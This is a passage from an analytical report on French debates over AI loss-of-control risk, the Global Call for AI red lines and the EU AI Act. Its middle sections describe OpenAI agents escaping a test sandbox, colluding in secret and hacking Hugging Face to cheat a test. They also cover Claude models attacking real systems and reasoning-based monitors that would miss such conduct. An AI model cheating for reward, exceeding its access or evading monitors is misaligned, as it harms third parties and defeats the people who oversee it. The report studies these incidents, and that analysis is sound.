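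Sifakis is the most useful of these signatories to the campaigners. Like LeCun, he is a French Turing Award winner with a public position on AI risk. He shared the 2007 award for methods that automatically check whether a system does what its designers specified, and nobody knows how to do this for a large language model. Lalonde and the climate scientist Jouzel know more about how governments respond to scientific warnings than about AI.

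France's lead disappears among academics. It has six, fewer than Italy (at least nine) or Britain (at least 14), even though the campaign was led from Paris. These counts include the remaining initial signatories in *Individual Signatories*, the campaign's longer list, and use the same rule for universities and public research bodies as the pause letter count. The six in France are Sifakis, Devillers, Jouzel, the philosopher Anne Alombert of Université Paris 8, Mounîm El-Yacoubi of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and Andreas Herzig of the CNRS, the national research organisation.

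Few signatories came from the French AI industry. One was Olivier Grisel, who works at the French company Probabl and is a developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Many employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, but none of the initial signatories lists Mistral as an employer.

More French researchers signed later, among them Rufin VanRullen of the CNRS, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and Céline Hudelot, a professor of computer science. So did two French members of the European Parliament, the Green David Cormand and the conservative Christophe Gomart, a retired general. The form asks for people "of significant standing or achievement", but the list also includes schoolteachers, students, a banker and a firefighter, so the number of later signatories is not very informative about what experts think.

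Campaigners also signed the call. Siméon Campos of SaferAI was an initial signatory, and Maxime Fournes of Pause IA added his name later. PauseAI and Tournesol, the association that Lê Nguyên Hoang helped to found, signed as organisations. No French trade union did, nor did La Quadrature du Net, Attac or the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, although the call covers unemployment, manipulation and human rights, issues on which these groups already campaign.

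### From signatures towards an agreement

CeSIA told donors that the Global Call would "deprecate quickly if not activated soon" and asked for at least $150,000 to fund diplomacy in the first half of 2026. Nine days before the deadline, nobody had pledged anything on the funding site, although the foundation Longview Philanthropy had recommended a separate grant of $2 million over two years.

The plan had two tracks. The first was for safety staff from rival laboratories to agree on common thresholds, which regulators could then adopt. CeSIA pointed out that OpenAI sets the danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic sets it at twofold. The second was for CeSIA to look for a "champion state" to take the idea to the G7 and the UN. It considered France ideal because the country held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the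 Security Council.

CeSIA wanted G7 governments to commit at their June summit to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown if a red line were crossed. This would have required them to prepare but not yet to act. CeSIA also wanted the General Assembly to adopt a resolution in September.

By mid-2026 the organisers had reported contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in five countries. Segerie's workshop at the Delhi summit in February brought together officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO. UNESCO's network of civil society and academic groups on AI ethics created a subgroup on red lines. These are real gains for an organisation of seven people, but they are mostly meetings, and the organisers are the source for them.

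The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk emerged "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. All six are among the examples on the campaign's website, so it is hard to tell how independent the agreement was. In the same account of what has happened since the launch, the organisers list Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch, among the leaders who have voiced support for binding limits.

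CeSIA set out seven levels of success in advance, which few campaigns do. The first two are that CeSIA learns something and that senior officials become more aware of the risks. The seventh is a UN resolution by the end of 2026 that starts negotiations. The campaign has plausibly reached the lower levels, but this is hard to check from outside. The fifth level requires laboratories to harmonise their thresholds, and so far their staff have only compared them.

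In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the signatories asked for, and there was no sign of a resolution to begin negotiating one. The Paris Call, which the Élysée published on 9 November, is a declaration, not a treaty. CeSIA had warned donors that it might not find a state to champion the agreement, in which case it would concentrate on the laboratories and the EU's AI Office. The deadline was always very ambitious. Negotiators needed more than a decade for the chemical weapons treaty, even though they agreed on what a chemical weapon was.

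### The superintelligence statement and later appeals

A month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a much narrower text. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The ban has no end date, unlike the pause proposed in 2023, and would not cover existing systems. The proposal is close to what Pause IA wants.

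By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures worldwide, four times as many as the pause letter. There is no reliable count for France.

Some French researchers who had signed earlier appeals disliked the whole subject. DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025) is an interview Devillers gave at an AI conference in Marseille in November 2025, and its headline quotes her. Two months earlier, the Global Call, with her name on its front page, had stated that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities".

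CeSIA's open letter of July 2026 to the European Commission was about enforcing the AI Act.

### What a signature shows

Alombert is a similar case to Devillers. In February 2025, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (Alombert, 2025), she called the idea of a coming superintelligence a "mythologie" and found it in the pause letter. She argued that the problem was badly framed, because we face an industrial revolution, controlled by a few companies, that automates writing and thinking, rather than the arrival of a digital mind. She feared that people would lose the ability to express themselves, that culture would become uniform and that disinformation would spread on an industrial scale. Seven months later she was an initial signatory of the Global Call.

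The call mentions disinformation and manipulation, and someone who fears both has good reason to want international limits, so Alombert's signature does not contradict her other views. But it is a mistake to infer from it that she is among the French academics worried about loss of control. No prominent French signatory appears to have withdrawn from any of these appeals, perhaps because the texts were broad enough for signatories to remain comfortable with them.

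A broad appeal collects more signatures than a narrow one, but a smaller share of them come from people who fear loss of control. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 100 French AI researchers have this fear. If half of them sign a broad appeal, and a quarter of the other 80 sign it for other reasons, it collects 30 signatures, only a third of them from researchers who fear loss of control. A narrow text that 30% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others would sign collects about seven signatures, six of them from worried researchers. Organisers who want a long list will usually choose the broad text.

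The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its explanations did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, and the organisers of the Global Call added a similar note to their own explanations. The Global Call's front page quotes eight signatories on their reasons, but none of them works in France.

Narrower texts are better evidence of what their signatories want from governments. People who signed the 2023 op-ed in Le Monde for binding European rules, or CeSIA's letter of July 2026, took a side on a particular law, but their signatures do not show whether they expect a catastrophe.

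The appeals are evidence against some sceptics' claim that no serious scientist takes the danger seriously. A few names are enough to refute it, and Hinton and Bengio have explained their fears at length elsewhere. The appeals do not show how many French researchers agree with LeCun, because none of them includes the number of people the organisers approached or the number who refused or never answered.

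## The dispute over whether loss of control is a real danger

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Anyone who expects this must believe that AI systems will become capable enough to do serious damage, that some will act outside their instructions, and that people will fail to stop them. A sceptic needs to reject only one of these claims, and French sceptics differed over which one they rejected.

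### What the sceptics denied in 2023 and 2024

Most of the French argument was about capability. LeCun thought AGI was possible in the long run, so he denied only that language models would become dangerous and left open whether a later design might.

His denial that systems would overstep their instructions was narrower than it looked, because it covered only machines that wish to dominate, not those that break rules to finish an ordinary task.

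Despite its "No", the Commission de l'IA largely accepted the claim about capability, but it did not discuss whether people could still correct machines that had overtaken them. The rapporteurs ranked AGI, the singularity and existential disaster in order of decreasing probability. The first two are about capability. Disaster would also require that a very capable system overstep and that nobody be able to stop it, and readers cannot tell which of these the rapporteurs doubted.

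French sceptics rarely said what evidence would change their minds. LeCun came closest to offering a test by listing abilities that current AI lacks, such as common sense and planning, but he did not say how well an AI would have to perform on them. The campaigners' tests were no easier to apply. Pause IA asks for proof that a model is controllable, but there is no accepted way to prove this, and nobody has yet defined the thresholds that CeSIA wants. When new evidence arrived in the summer of 2026, neither side had committed to a result that would count against its position.

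### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at LeCun's former employer Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving and urged people not to hand control to it. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence.

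He had already made an exception for mathematics a month earlier, at a round table in Seoul on 12 October. Park Ji-eun of the South Korean news site iNews24 reported him as saying that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software matters most here because breaking into a computer is software work.

At the end of October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a new study. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, they claim that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds, it supports LeCun's view that making language models bigger is a poor way to get AI to understand the physical world. It doesn't reduce what those models can already do on a computer network, and a more efficient way to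 reach that understanding could also bring very capable systems sooner. LeCun said in Seoul that robots would need an entirely new kind of AI, able to predict what comes next and do things nobody had trained it to do. If someone builds such an AI, his objection about capability will no longer apply.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI meant to keep them in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. An unreleased research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

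OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they left each other messages in a shared software store, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm".

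Most of them had already found the correct answers by cheating. But some had read online that the grading program would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they told the rest. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused over this, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join in, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

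OpenAI concluded that its models had been misaligned: they cheated for reward, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and took on one another's goals. It found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that further training had reinforced the cheating. The company also faulted itself for not applying the safeguards it uses for its public models. In later tests, the public ChatGPT set-up made the model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the research model and paused part of the training of its latest models. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

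People did stop the agents, but only after missing earlier warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know how much it mattered. They had the affected system rebuilt, but the agents were back online on 8 July, the day the work ended. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the runs, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet connection.

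Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, suspected a criminal attack and told the police. It learned only days later that the attack had come from OpenAI's models. The break-in had begun on a Saturday. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### Anthropic's two explanations

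After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

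Anthropic first judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had, "arguably reasonably", believed that real systems were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, and had largely abandoned that explanation. It now saw biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs.

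The change was based on experiments. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the real incident, which Anthropic had at first found encouraging, but it continued its attack in most of the reruns.

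The July review had found the behaviour in six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That sounds reassuring until one looks at how the models behave in the same situation again. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The rare thing was the situation, at least for Mythos 5. (The models said that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so these percentages may not apply to real systems.)

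Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Narrow goals and working off switches

These incidents largely settle whether AI systems will act outside their instructions, since models from two companies did so. They did it for the narrow goal of passing a test. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

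Neither company's account shows that the agents wanted power, but OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The campaigners' theory predicts this behaviour, and LeCun's argument about motive does not address it.

The incidents also do not show that people were unable to shut the systems down. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI. The models kept running on the company's own machines, where staff could turn them off. FAI still describes the system as having "gone rogue". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's stricter definition, which reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. The article also asks whether the agents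 would have resisted a shutdown that threatened their test results. OpenAI describes no such resistance, though the agents may never have known that a shutdown was coming.

An off switch is only useful if somebody notices when to use it, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. OpenAI calculated that its program for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, had it been running on these tests. Less than two weeks later, *Le directeur scientifique d'OpenAI indique perdre le contrôle sur le raisonnement* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported a warning from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

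### French readings of the incidents

Pause IA's *Pour la première fois, une IA s’est échappée de son confinement* (2026), a translation of a PauseAI article, appeared the day after OpenAI admitted its role. It argues that the models had shown both the capability and the propensity to do harm, "exactement la combinaison que nous redoutions". This was a fair reading of the facts. The article also claims that the system knew it was doing wrong and did not care, and that such a model tries "par nature" to get round its barriers. OpenAI's later findings do not fit these claims well, since some agents refused to take part and the public set-up made attacks far rarer. Pause IA predicted that a model would next copy itself onto other machines, but this did not happen in any of these incidents.

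CeSIA's newsletter also reported the break-in in July. The events support its demand for compulsory incident reports, because Anthropic discovered a January break-in only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. But they complicate CeSIA's call for outside evaluation, because all these incidents took place during safety tests, and Anthropic's happened in an environment that an outside partner had built. More testing of dangerous abilities gives models more opportunities to escape, unless the law also specifies how evaluators must contain them.

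The CEA, a state research body best known for nuclear energy, addressed the public on 6 August in *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026). In it, Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who runs the AI programme at the CEA-List institute, discussed what the incident revealed about how AI works. The CEA offered readers a technical explanation, while Pause IA wanted them to write to their member of parliament.

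Two of Hugging Face's French founders drew different lessons from the attack on their company. Thomas Wolf called it a wake-up call for the whole industry, according to *Hugging Face Calls Autonomous OpenAI Model Attack a Wake Up Call*. Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council in September that the danger was "l'asymétrie" (asymmetry), and argued for open AI because closed models had failed to defend his company, as Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reported. Defenders do need good tools, but Delangue's business also depends on sharing open models. OpenAI expects such models to reach similar capabilities soon, and nobody can quarantine a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

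Some of the French technology press tried to separate the evidence from the stories around it. Begeek's *Sécurité IA* (2026) accepts that models have lied and hacked but rejects a rumour that they had already filled the internet with self-copying code. It also gives little weight to a suggestion from Noam Brown of OpenAI that even a fully disconnected computer might not contain an AI, because two machines can exchange signals through heat. In the 2015 experiments he cited, the computers stood almost side by side and exchanged at most about 8 bits an hour, a rate at which one page of text would take about 12 weeks to send.

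Laurence Devillers gave the most recent warning in an interview on the parliamentary channel Public Sénat on 4 December, headlined *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* (without guardrails, we are heading for major risks). Jourdin (2026) introduces the interview with the question of whether AI can escape its creators. A year earlier, Devillers had appeared under a headline that called talk of superintelligence marketing. The tone is different, but she had been asking for guardrails since she signed the pause letter in 2023, and one can want them without expecting machines to take over.

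### Who changed position

On 1 October, Yann LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity, that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, and that developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers.

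That last point concerns human misuse, whereas the agents at Hugging Face took actions nobody had requested. Gradual progress is a better argument, because it gives people time to learn from small accidents. But OpenAI missed signals for weeks, which shows that people may learn slowly. LeCun also said that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft. CeSIA likes the comparison with aviation too, but aircraft makers need a certificate from an outside authority before they can sell a plane.

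There is no clear case of a prominent French scientist who dismissed the danger in 2023 and accepts it now. The nearest French example is Noyon, an essayist who admitted in September that sceptics like him might be wrong to rule out a catastrophe. The companies changed their positions more. Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks, and by mid-September the large AI developers were asking for a slowdown. Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) attributed their call to a fear of losing control.

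Professional interests may explain some of the French reactions. LeCun's new company, for instance, is betting against language models. But an honest sceptic could also have learned from the summer's incidents and barely changed their estimate of the overall risk. Suppose someone had put the chance of sufficient capability at 10%, the chance that such a system would overstep at 20%, and the chance that people would then fail to stop it at 10%. The combined risk would be one in 500. Raising the chance of overstepping to 95% because of the incidents would bring it to just under 1%, which is still easy to treat as remote. Pause IA had expected models to overstep all along, so the same evidence changed its estimate very little.

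Besides overstepping, the agents in these incidents got out of an environment that OpenAI had tested, and they went on for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing. If that leads the same sceptic to double the other two figures as well, the result is nearly 4%.

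## The dispute over whether safety rules would cost France its AI industry

Someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at a few per cent may still be unwilling to give up much to reduce it. In France, the fear was that safety rules would mean losing the national AI industry. France made this argument in the negotiations on the AI Act, rather than LeCun's argument about what language models lack.

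### Mistral and the danger of dependence

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in April 2023 with about 15 colleagues. They had worked for large American companies and expected a few such companies to dominate the market. In May 2026 Mensch testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence that Mistral had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a research budget of €1 billion for the year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). All its main competitors are outside Europe.

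People can want to protect such a company without believing that AI is safe. Mensch expects European employers to spend the equivalent of 10% of their payroll on AI within three or four years, or about €1 trillion a year by his estimate. If they buy it from foreign suppliers, their money will fund research abroad. A foreign supplier can also cut off the service, which matters most to armies. Mensch warned that without its own AI France would become "un État vassal" (a vassal state).

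A month later, the United States briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In a question to the government in the Assemblée nationale (*Accès à Fable 5*), the deputy Paul Midy asked how the French would react if their Rafale fighters needed Donald Trump's permission to take off. The ban showed that the danger of relying on American suppliers was real. It is good evidence that Europe needs its own suppliers, but not that safety rules threaten them.

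That second claim rests on fixed costs. Companies of every size have to study the law, document their models and answer regulators. Mensch said Mistral could afford its five-person compliance team, but that needing one would frighten a new founder. Five people are 0.5% of Mistral's present staff and would have been a third of the original 15. He added that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels, so they usually get new rules applied in ways that suit them.

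### France's position in late 2023

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, set duties according to how people used a system. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

Mensch objected that a model was like a programming language. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he said that nobody regulates the language C even though someone might write malware in it. The comparison is weak because a trained model may contain knowledge of how to attack a hospital's computers, and C does not. A company that builds on someone else's model also cannot easily find out what that model learned in training.

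Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and its public affairs adviser until February 2024, was still making a similar argument in 2026, when he told the inquiry that the law bans hitting people with hammers but does not regulate hammers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was thinking of social media algorithms, but two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

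O was France's digital minister until May 2022. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, and he sat with Mensch on the Commission de l'IA. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against business lobbying, reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, but it does not say that he broke the ban. According to PYMNTS, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral of influencing the government to weaken the law.

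O said under oath that his positions had not changed "d'un iota". As a minister in 2022, he had called for more regulation of AI in Europe, even if that meant different rules from America's. That call can be reconciled with his objection to rules on the models themselves, since he accepts strict rules on risky uses. But his account of where the rules on models came from is doubtful. He blamed the pause letter of March 2023, but EU governments had already added general-purpose systems to their draft in November 2022.

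Mistral had access to the government. Its representatives dined with President Macron at the Élysée, along with Stanislas Polu, founder of the start-up Dust. Polu wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron announce it the next. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of influence, although it concerns Polu and not O. The German developer Aleph Alpha was pressing the German government in the same direction.

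In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The only compulsory part was a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies that broke the code would face no penalties at first, but governments would consider penalties if companies repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency rules.

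The three governments also rejected stricter rules for the most powerful models. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* notes that negotiators had already agreed on such a tiered approach. Agence Europe called the joint paper a U-turn.

### The fourteen specialists' reply

On 27 November Le Monde published a reply from fourteen AI specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe. They argued that a weak law would harm French industry. France's strengths are in aircraft, cars, energy and health, where companies succeed by guaranteeing that critical functions work. Those companies would increasingly build on foundation models that even their designers do not fully understand. If the law exempted the designers, the companies using their models would be liable for faults they had not caused and could not fix.

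The specialists thought compliance would help European developers too, as a mark of trust that would win customers. They supported the Parliament's version, which required independent experts to test foundation models before they went on sale and regularly afterwards.

This was a better reply than another warning about catastrophe, because it raised the question of which French industry the government meant to protect. Far more French companies will use foundation models than will build them. But contrary to what the specialists would have predicted, in July 2025 the heads of 46 large companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Carrefour, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act, as Gale (2025) reported in *European companies call on EU to delay start of AI Act*. According to Pinsent Masons, the request covered the duties of model developers as well as the companies' own. The companies complained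 of unfinished guidelines, so they may have wanted clearer rules rather than weaker ones. Still, they did not treat the duties on developers as a protection they urgently needed.

Mensch's own testimony gives some support to the idea of a mark of trust. He said that customers ask Mistral to make its models write more secure code.

### What the final law kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. It imposed transparency duties on every developer of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models passed a threshold of training computation. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the deal a victory for the French, German and Italian front because it removed most of the Parliament's binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights. The group also says only GPT-4 passed the threshold at the time.

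However, the three governments did not get what their paper asked for. They had opposed a separate tier for powerful models and any binding rules beyond the model card, and the law contains both. They came closer on penalties, because the European Commission could not enforce the duties until a year after they began in August 2025. The law kept the specialists' principle that developers must answer for their models, but it did not include the compulsory independent testing before sale that they wanted. Legal critics writing in Verfassungsblog (2023) also regretted that the law did not require every foundation model to undergo red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

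Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but workable and not Europe's biggest problem.

Weeks after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and provided computing power. Critics of the lobbying campaign felt deceived, since Mistral had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. The partnership also illustrates the problem Mensch describes, because a European developer that needs a lot of computing power has few European suppliers.

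### The Digital Omnibus

In 2023 France argued that Europe should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology. The AI Act's "high-risk" rules do this by covering systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess borrowers. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, supported delaying them. Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025) quotes her as saying that Europe must not "hinder our companies' ability to innovate" while the United States and China led the race. Sweden and Czechia also wanted a delay, but Spain and the Netherlands thought it would weaken the law before it had a chance to work, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*.

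France opposed strict rules on models, arguing that Europe should regulate uses instead, and then asked to postpone the rules on uses. Concern for competitiveness explains both positions better than any principle about what to regulate. O was more consistent. He told the inquiry that he regretted the delay, especially where children use AI, even though the rules would not benefit his new company, which sells AI-based educational products to parents.

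The European Commission included the delay in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were late. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, CeSIA replied that Article 41 of the Act allowed the Commission to issue temporary specifications instead. CeSIA also objected that providers could exempt their own systems from the high-risk category without recording the decision in the public EU database.

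French opinion was divided. The start-up association France Digitale found the proposal generally beneficial to young companies. The Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* called the wider package a risk to citizens' digital rights, and the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) advised against slowing the regulation of high-risk systems. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the AI part by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Texte adopté du Parlement, 1ère lecture/lecture unique*, 2026). Most high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Le Hénanff had already welcomed the agreement at the inquiry that also heard Mensch and O (*Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026).

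The delay mainly affects rules on present harms, such as unfair recruitment software. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned.

### Who has to comply, and at what cost

There is very little evidence of what the rules cost. Chatelain said the inquiry had looked for economic studies of how the EU's older data protection law had affected companies, but nobody could supply one. O had none either, and when she asked him which articles of the AI Act caused problems, he could not remember. The best available figure is Mensch's five employees, who also handle data protection and copyright, so the AI Act accounts for only part of their cost.

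O's main complaint was that the law regulates powerful models even when a small company trains them for a harmless purpose. Mensch said in evidence that €10,000 rents half a graphics processor for a year, or €20,000 for a whole one. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 790 years to perform the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Spreading the work over many processors would take less time but cost the same, roughly €16 million for computing alone. Few companies with ten employees can afford that. But newer chips do the same work for less money, and O is right that small companies will find it easier to train powerful models in future, so the threshold will catch more of them unless officials raise it.

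O also told the inquiry that developers above the threshold must request authorisation. The Act requires them to notify the European Commission and manage the risks, but not to wait for permission.

The fines give small companies a better reason to worry. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A company with €1 billion in revenue, which Mistral hopes to reach in 2026, could be fined up to €30 million. One with €50 million could still be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its revenue. Regulators can impose much less, but investors in a young company will notice the maximum.

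CeSIA answers that the law imposes nothing on users and concerns only a handful of leading developers. This is true of the rules on systemic risk but not of the whole Act. Since August 2026, for example, some businesses that use but do not develop AI systems have had transparency duties.

CeSIA also points out that the AI Act did not exist when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it cannot explain why Europe was behind. Mensch and O mostly blame causes other than the Act. Mensch called the lack of a single European market the heaviest burden, because each country has its own labour law, taxes and rules on employee shares. O saw funding as the main problem. Despite the investments promised at the Paris summit, he doubted that European investors could provide the billions a growing AI company needs. But he also asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the AI Act, which nobody can answer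 with confidence.

### The letter of July 2026

CeSIA and its partners addressed their open letter of 9 July on enforcement to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible for technology. Their request concerned models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed the letter. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, also signed.

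CeSIA reversed Mistral's argument by presenting enforcement as a matter of sovereignty. The law applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, so a regulator that can examine their models and order changes has some power over the companies Europe depends on. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, without publishing any safety evaluation.

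European officials could not have used this power to restore access to Fable 5, and they may also lack staff. CeSIA reported in *Téléphone rouge* that six members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum had asked in May for more staff and money for the AI Office, which enforces these rules.

Mensch accused an American competitor of marketing through fear, and said Mistral's models could find all the software flaws attributed to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If he is right, regulators should scrutinise Mistral's models as closely as Anthropic's, even though Mistral is French.

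### The comparison with aircraft

In the same month CeSIA compared the AI Act with CS-25, the European safety standard for large aeroplanes. Under CS-25, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, equivalent to less than one failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency checks the manufacturer's evidence, and its own pilots take part in test flights before the aircraft enters service.

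The comparison with aviation is a good argument for outside inspection. The American regulator left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. Airbus also shows that a European company can lead the world under strict rules that bind its foreign competitors too. However, very few companies build large airliners. Mensch would expect this in a heavily regulated industry, but the cost of developing an aircraft would keep the number low anyway.

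The figure of one in a billion does not carry over to AI. Aircraft engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, because confirming it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation requires known failure rates and parts that fail independently. Nobody knows how often an AI model will break its instructions in an unfamiliar situation, and copies of the same model share the same flaws.

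The standard might also be too lax for AI. If a million copies of a model run at once, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour means one failure every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks.

CeSIA claims that aviation developed because of its safety standards, but offers no evidence. O drew the opposite lesson, saying that aviation would not exist if governments had fixed the rules before inventors built aeroplanes and died in them. He is right that much of aviation safety came from studying accidents. But the first pilots risked mainly their own lives, and others could study each crash and build safer aircraft. Developers can learn from the break-in at Hugging Face in the same way, but after a catastrophe it could be too late to correct the rules.

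## Access to the media and the views of the French public

Most of the argument over loss of control and the AI Act took place among specialists. CeSIA wanted a wider audience because its founders think officials listen to the worries of their families and colleagues as well as to briefings. Pause IA needed one even more, since its strategy depends on voters. Both groups were small, so they looked for people who already had an audience.

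### A YouTube video with four million views

In its launch statement, CeSIA reported that it had advised, worked with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, and that one of the resulting videos had passed three million views in a month. In a funding appeal on Manifund, CeSIA identified the video's creator as Ego and reported more than four million views in its first months. Donors could check the total on YouTube, which displays the view count under each video.

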